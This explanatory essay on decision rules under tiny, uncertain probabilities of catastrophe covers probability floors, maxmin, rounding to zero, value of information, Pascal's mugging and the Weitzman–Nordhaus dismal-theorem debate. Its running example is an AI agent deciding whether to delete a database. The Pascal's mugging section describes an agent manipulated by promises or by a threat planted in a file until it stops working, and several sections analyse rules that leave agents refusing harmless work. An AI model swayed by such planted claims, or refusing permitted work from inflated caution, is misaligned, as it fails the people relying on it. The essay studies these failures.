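A floor on the probability keeps the agent from using an estimate of zero. The agent uses at least, say, 1 in 100,000, whatever the script outputs. The correction for argument failure added about the same amount to the estimate, but that correction shrinks when someone finds a second argument or better evidence, while a floor stays fixed. After 100 million clean trials, an agent with this floor would still refuse the command, so it has no reason to test anything.

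With a floor $f$ and a penalty $L$, the agent can never take an action that carries any chance of the penalty if its benefit is below $fL$, which is 10 here. A floor of 1 in a million would lower that limit to 1, and a floor of 1 in 10 million would lower it to 0.1. Choosing a floor therefore means choosing the smallest benefit for which the agent may ever risk the penalty, and it is probably easier to start from that benefit. If the penalty were infinite, no finite benefit would be enough to justify the risk.

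If the agent lists ten separate ways of losing the database and applies the floor to each, the floors add up to 1 in 10,000, so an agent that lists hazards more carefully will think its actions more dangerous. Applying the floor once, to the total, avoids this. If a full disk could also destroy the database, the floor has to apply to refraining as well. When both options are at the floor, their estimated risks are equal and the agent takes the option with the larger benefit.

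### Judging by the worst probability in a range

Someone who can't defend a single probability may still be able to defend a range. In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed the *maxmin* rule for this situation. The agent finds each option's lowest expected value across the range, then picks the option whose lowest value is highest. For a range from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100,000, the lowest expected value is −9 for acting and 0 for refusing, so the agent refuses.

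Maxmin uses only the highest probability in the range. If an agent gives 98% credence to a probability of 1 in 10 million and 2% to 1 in 100,000, the mean is about 3 in 10 million and acting is worth +0.7, but maxmin still rules it out. If five experts supply the range, the most pessimistic expert's estimate determines the decision. An analyst who wants the command to run can cap the range at 1 in 2 million, where the lowest result is +0.5. Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent has a similar weakness in the setting that determines how many models of the world it considers.

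An older and much stricter rule considers only the worst *outcome* and ignores probability. Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, calls this version maxmin and tests it on a new heart drug that will probably save thousands of lives. Experts see a 0.001% chance that the trials missed a serious long-term problem, which could harm millions of people. The worst-outcome rule rejects the drug, even though the expected number of people harmed is only 50 if the problem would harm five million. Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule could approve the drug, because when everyone agrees on the probability, the range contains only one value and the rule is the same as maximizing expected value.

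Both versions can fail when every option is dangerous. Phillips-Robins points out that research on new pathogens might stop the next pandemic or cause it, and that no policy rules out a pandemic, so a policymaker who looks only at the worst outcome has no basis for choosing. The version with a range gives an answer, but it tends to favour whichever option people have studied more. If nobody has studied the risk of leaving the disk full, and it could be anywhere up to 1 in 50,000, the lowest result for refusing is −20 and the agent runs the command after all.

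Phillips-Robins also doubts that a range is ever needed. John Maynard Keynes held that for some questions, such as whether there will be a European war, there is no basis for any probability. The reply, which goes back to Milton Friedman, is that people who won't state a probability still have to decide, and their decision shows roughly what they believe. Someone who takes the New York subway to work evidently thinks an attack that day very unlikely. This shows that the agent can't avoid choosing, but not that a precise number lies behind the choice. If the agent runs the command, we learn only that it acted as if the risk were below 1 in a million. It can be more honest to describe such a belief with a range than with a single number, but maxmin then ignores everything in the range except one end.

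### Rounding tiny probabilities to zero

Rounding small probabilities down to zero avoids this paralysis, and it is common. According to Phillips-Robins, the US Supreme Court has allowed agencies to treat some small and uncertain risks of disaster as zero. Phillips-Robins proposes reforms, including a principle that agencies should not ignore a risk merely because it falls below an arbitrary threshold.

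An agent that treats every risk below 1 in a million as zero ignores the size of the penalty. Suppose it performs a million acts that each carry a 9 in 10 million risk of catastrophe. It counts the total risk as zero, but the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 59%. With the running example's penalty, the agent happens to be right to act, because each act is still worth +0.1. If the penalty were 100 million, each act would be worth −89, and the agent would still perform them all. The decision also depends on how the work is divided, because a manager who assessed the million acts as one project would see a 59% risk, which is well above the threshold. Dividing up the hazards has the same effect. If there are twenty ways of losing the database, each with a probability of 5 in 10 million, the agent ignores all of them, although together they add up to 1 in 100,000.

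Ignoring outcomes below a probability threshold can leave out much of the expected loss, even when the threshold sounds strict. Quiggin (2018), in *Why extremely unlikely climate events matter*, notes that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change calls outcomes "extremely unlikely" if their probability is at most 5%. By that definition, car crashes and death in any given year are also extremely unlikely, yet people insure against both. Quiggin attributes about half or more of the expected welfare loss from climate change to such outcomes.

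In *Bounding the Long Tail*, a preprint about the design of AI agents, Razdan looks for a threshold that isn't arbitrary. An agent's reasoning always has some chance of having failed completely, through a hardware fault, corrupted software or deception. Razdan suggests that the agent ignore any hypothesis less likely than such a failure, because the failure would better explain any evidence for the hypothesis. For a well-designed system, the chance of failure might be 1 in 10 billion or less, and the rule would then never affect the running example.

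Real agents are probably much less reliable. If an agent's reasoning fails 1 time in 1,000, the rule lets it ignore a 1 in 100,000 chance of catastrophe, so the least reliable agents may ignore the largest dangers. Ord and colleagues also start from the possibility that reasoning has failed, but they conclude that it should raise a risk estimate. Their conclusion seems better for harms, because faulty reasoning is as much a reason to doubt a finding of safety as a finding of danger. Razdan answers the worry about ignored disasters by leaving them to specialised safety analyses with their own thresholds, and so concedes that the rule is unsuitable for this kind of decision.

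If the penalty $L$ is finite, the agent can safely round some probabilities to zero. Outcomes with a total probability of $q$ can add at most $qL$ to the expected penalty. If the penalty is 1 million and the agent can accept an error of 0.1 in the value of acting, it can ignore a group of outcomes whose combined probability is below 1 in 10 million. With a penalty of 100 million, the limit falls to 1 in a billion. The agent still has to know that the total is that small, which is the original problem, but it doesn't have to examine every conceivable outcome.

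### The price of finding out

None of these rules considers the option of learning more before choosing. Suppose the agent thinks 1 in 10 million and 1 in 100,000 equally likely. Acting is worth about −4 on average, so the agent should refuse and get 0. If it could first learn which probability is correct, it would act in the half of cases where the risk is low and gain 0.9, and refuse in the other half. Perfect information is therefore worth

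$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.9 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 0 - 0 = 0.45.$$

If the benefit of 1 is an hour of work saved, the agent should spend up to 27 minutes finding out which risk is right. This limit doesn't grow with the penalty, because an agent that would otherwise refuse can gain no more from information than the benefit it would have passed up. Information is worth the most when acting and refusing are equally good. This happens at a 1 in 11 chance of the higher risk, where perfect information is worth 0.82.

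Real advice is worth less than perfect advice, and its value falls quickly as it becomes less accurate. In the next table, the agent asks a human reviewer who can tell the two risk levels apart with a given accuracy.

| Reviewer's accuracy | Value of acting after a "safe" verdict | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | −0.09 | 0 |
| 95% | +0.41 | 0.20 |
| 99% | +0.80 | 0.40 |
| 100% | +0.90 | 0.45 |

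A reviewer who is right nine times in ten doesn't help the agent, because the agent should refuse whatever the verdict. Mistaken approvals cause nearly all the damage. A reviewer who wrongly blocks half of the low-risk commands but wrongly approves only 1% of the high-risk ones is worth 0.18. One who blocks no low-risk commands but approves 10% of the high-risk ones is worth nothing. The agents described earlier that ask for help in unfamiliar situations need mentors who very rarely approve high-risk commands, even if those mentors block many low-risk ones.

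Testing has a similar threshold. From this starting belief, the agent would need about 233,000 clean trials before acting became worthwhile, so a shorter test can't change its choice and is worth nothing. A test of 500,000 trials is worth about 0.40 times the benefit of running the command once. That is less than a millionth of the benefit per trial, which is too little to justify testing a command that the agent will run only once. If the agent expects to run the command 100,000 times at the same stakes, the test is worth about 40,000 times the benefit of one run, or nearly five minutes of work per trial.

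A reversible first step can be worth more than perfect knowledge of the probability. The agent could rename a folder before deleting it and wait a day to see whether anything stops working. If this reduces the payoff by 0.1 and reveals 99% of the cases in which deletion would have destroyed the database, the remaining expected penalty is about 0.05. Renaming first and then deleting is then worth about 0.85, compared with 0.45 for knowing the probability perfectly, because the test reveals whether this particular deletion would do harm. An agent that knows only that the risk is 1 in 100,000 has to give up 99,999 harmless deletions to avoid one disaster.

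### Pascal's mugging

Caution can also make an agent easy to manipulate. In Nick Bostrom's 2009 thought experiment *Pascal's mugging*, an unarmed mugger asks for a wallet and promises an enormous reward in return. The victim doesn't believe the promise, but the mugger can keep raising the reward until the expected value favours handing over the wallet.

Razdan sets out the arithmetic for an AI agent. If an action would lose the agent $c$, and the agent gives a probability $p$ to a stranger's promise of a reward $R$ for doing it, the action is worth

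$$pR - c.$$

Any promise above $c/p$ reverses the agent's choice. At $p$ = 1 in a billion, a promise of a trillion makes the agent accept a loss of up to 1,000. The stranger never has to keep the promise, and can get the agent to do almost anything this way. Threats work the same way. An agent might read in a file that running any command will cause a disaster of a trillion units. If it gives this a probability of 1 in a billion, it will stop working altogether.

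A floor on $p$ makes the agent more vulnerable, because $p$ stays fixed while the stranger raises the stakes. To resist, the agent must be able to assign probabilities that fall faster than the claims grow. Suppose it believes a claim of size $S$ with probability $1/S^2$. A threat of 1,000 then has an expected penalty of 0.001, and a threat of 1 million has one of 0.000001, so exaggerating weakens the threat. Phillips-Robins describes plausible models of Bayesian updating in which the expected value of an action eventually declines in this way as the claimed payoff rises. A claim that a policy will save ten lives may be right, but a claim that it will save billions suggests a mistake in the evaluation.

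An agent may also refuse all such offers as a policy, since paying one mugger encourages others. But this reason applies only to deliberate manipulation, and an honest researcher with a wild theory can present the agent with the same numbers.

Ignoring all small probabilities also has a drawback. Phillips-Robins gives an argument that starts from a 99.999% chance of saving a million lives, which is clearly better than saving one life for certain. A slightly smaller chance of saving vastly more lives seems better still. Repeating this step often enough leads to preferring a minuscule chance of an astronomical benefit over saving one life for certain, and anyone who rejects that conclusion has to say which step was wrong.

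A finite maximum payoff stops the chain, because once the payoff reaches the maximum, a further step lowers the chance of success and adds nothing. In the running example, suppose the largest penalty the agent recognises is 1,000,000. If it gives a threat a probability of 1 in a billion, the stranger can't extract more than 0.001, whatever he claims. A probability floor of 1 in 100,000 raises that limit to 10 per threat, and the stranger can make many threats. A finite value also shows when a serious proposal is too speculative. Phillips-Robins cites Richard Posner's minimum estimate of $600 trillion for the cost of human extinction. On that estimate, a 1 in a million chance of preventing extinction is worth $600 million, while a 1 in a trillion chance is worth $600. Many other estimates are far higher, and they raise the amount worth spending in proportion.

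Razdan objects that a maximum changes the agent's goals to suit the theory, and that a reward could include something that raises the maximum, such as more computing power. The first objection matters less for a designer, who has to specify some penalty anyway. A more practical problem is that the agent treats all losses above the maximum as equal. If losing one database already counts as the maximum of 1,000,000, losing a thousand counts the same, so after losing one the agent has no reason to protect the rest.

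### The dismal theorem

Sometimes nobody knows the maximum loss. The economist Martin Weitzman showed how much trouble this causes in a result about climate change that he called the dismal theorem. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), he asks how much consumption people today should give up to provide one extra unit two centuries from now.

1. An extra unit is worth more to people who have less. If $C$ is future consumption as a fraction of today's, the extra unit is worth $C^{-\eta}$. With $\eta = 2$, people with a tenth of today's consumption value it 100 times as much.
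2. The logarithm of $C$ follows a bell curve, but nobody knows how wide the curve is. People have to estimate the width from a limited number of observations.
3. Averaging over all the widths that fit the observations gives a curve with heavier tails, Student's t. Its tail probabilities fall only as a power of the distance from the centre.
4. The value of the extra unit grows exponentially with the same distance. An exponential eventually outgrows any power, so the expected value is infinite.

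More observations make the tail thinner, but no finite number of them removes the problem. Taken literally, the theorem implies that society should spend nearly all its output on preventing climate change. Weitzman doesn't recommend this. He makes the answer finite by setting a minimum level of consumption, based on what people would pay to reduce the risk of a civilisation-ending disaster. If avoiding certain ruin is worth 100 times a year's consumption, the minimum is about 1% of today's level, where an extra unit of consumption is worth about 10,000 times what it is worth today. If avoiding ruin is worth 1,000 times a year's consumption, the minimum is 0.1% and the extra unit is worth about a million times as much as today. So a tenfold change in the value of avoiding ruin, which hardly anyone can estimate, changes the value of an extra unit in the worst case by a factor of 100.

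Pindyck (2010), in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, argues that no extra unit of consumption could have infinite value, and that a very large value is quite different from an infinite one. The paper compares a fat-tailed and a thin-tailed distribution for warming, both of which give about a 10% chance of at least 4.5 °C. In the paper, consumption falls by about 90% at 10 °C. The table shows the expected value of an extra unit of consumption when $\eta = 2$ and the unit's value stops rising at a given temperature.

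| Value stops rising at | Fat tail | Thin tail |
|---|---|---|
| 8 °C | 11.0 | 12.2 |
| 10 °C | 12.8 | 12.6 |
| 15 °C | 17.0 | 13.0 |
| 50 °C | 39.3 | 13.0 |
| Never | Infinite | 13.0 |

Any limit removes the infinity, and with a limit at 8 °C the thin tail justifies slightly more spending than the fat one. This supports Pindyck's claim that a fat tail doesn't by itself call for extreme measures. But the table also supports Weitzman. The limit barely matters with a thin tail, but moving it from 8 °C to 50 °C with a fat tail more than triples the answer, and we have no evidence for where to set it.

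### Nordhaus's reply

William Nordhaus, who pioneered the economic modelling of climate change, accepts that analysts should take tail risks seriously but doubts that the dismal theorem applies widely. He describes its conditions as limited in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) and examines them in detail in a discussion draft, *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010). One condition is that utility has no lower limit as consumption approaches zero. A society with such preferences would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if its chance of hitting the Earth were 1 in 10<sup>1,000,000</sup>, whereas real societies tolerate tiny risks when prevention is extremely expensive.

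The other condition is a very fat tail. In a simplified model where the chance of extreme losses follows a power law with index $k$, the expected value of an extra unit is infinite only if $\eta$ is at least $k + 1$. Nordhaus estimated $k$ at about 2.3 to 4.5, using ten-year falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007 and a second set of historical disasters. With $k = 3$, the theorem would need an $\eta$ of at least 4, but Weitzman considers 2 plausible. However, the worst cases in these records come mostly from wars and commodity price swings in single countries, which could trade with the rest of the world and receive aid from it. These cases are weak evidence about a disaster that affects every country at once.

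The draft also suggests a check, illustrated with building codes for earthquakes. A planner first considers only earthquakes with at least a 1% chance per year, then lowers the cutoff to 0.1% and 0.01%, and checks whether the recommended distance from the fault stops changing. If it keeps growing, the rarest earthquakes dominate the decision and there is no best policy. With a fixed penalty, the agent's decision always settles eventually, because the outcomes not yet included can add at most their total probability times 1,000,000.

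Weitzman (2009), in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, agrees that real losses are finite and that nobody would pay everything to avoid them. He objects that any cap on losses gives a large finite answer that depends on obscure details of the cap. He concludes that economists should show how their results change under many assumptions about extreme losses, and admit when the results don't hold up. Nordhaus (2011), in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change*, doesn't claim otherwise, and finds no universal rule for when to use standard cost-benefit analysis.

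In the running example, the expected penalty can't be infinite, however uncertain the probability is, because it can't exceed the full penalty of 1,000,000. Weitzman's objection still applies to the choice of that number. If the designer could just as easily have written 100 million, the break-even probability could have been 1 in 100 million, and the agent's choice depends as much on a guess about the penalty as on an estimate of the risk. The designer can at least recalculate the choice with both penalties. At an estimate of 1 in 10 million, the agent acts with the smaller penalty and refuses with the larger one, but at 1 in a billion it acts with both.

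The two economists also disagree about waiting. Critics of the theorem, including Nordhaus, reply that people can learn how bad warming will be and change course. Weitzman answers that this works for pollutants that clear quickly, such as ozone, but that about 35% of any carbon dioxide added to the air is still there after 100 years and about 20% after 1,000. By the time people learned that they were heading for a catastrophe, it might be too late to avoid it. Pindyck notes that preventive spending is irreversible too, because money spent on insulating homes and improving cars can't be recovered if the danger turns out to be small. An agent deciding whether to wait can also cause irreversible losses either way. If it deletes a database, it can't get the data back, and if it waits while the full disk stops a hospital's records system, the hours lost are gone too.
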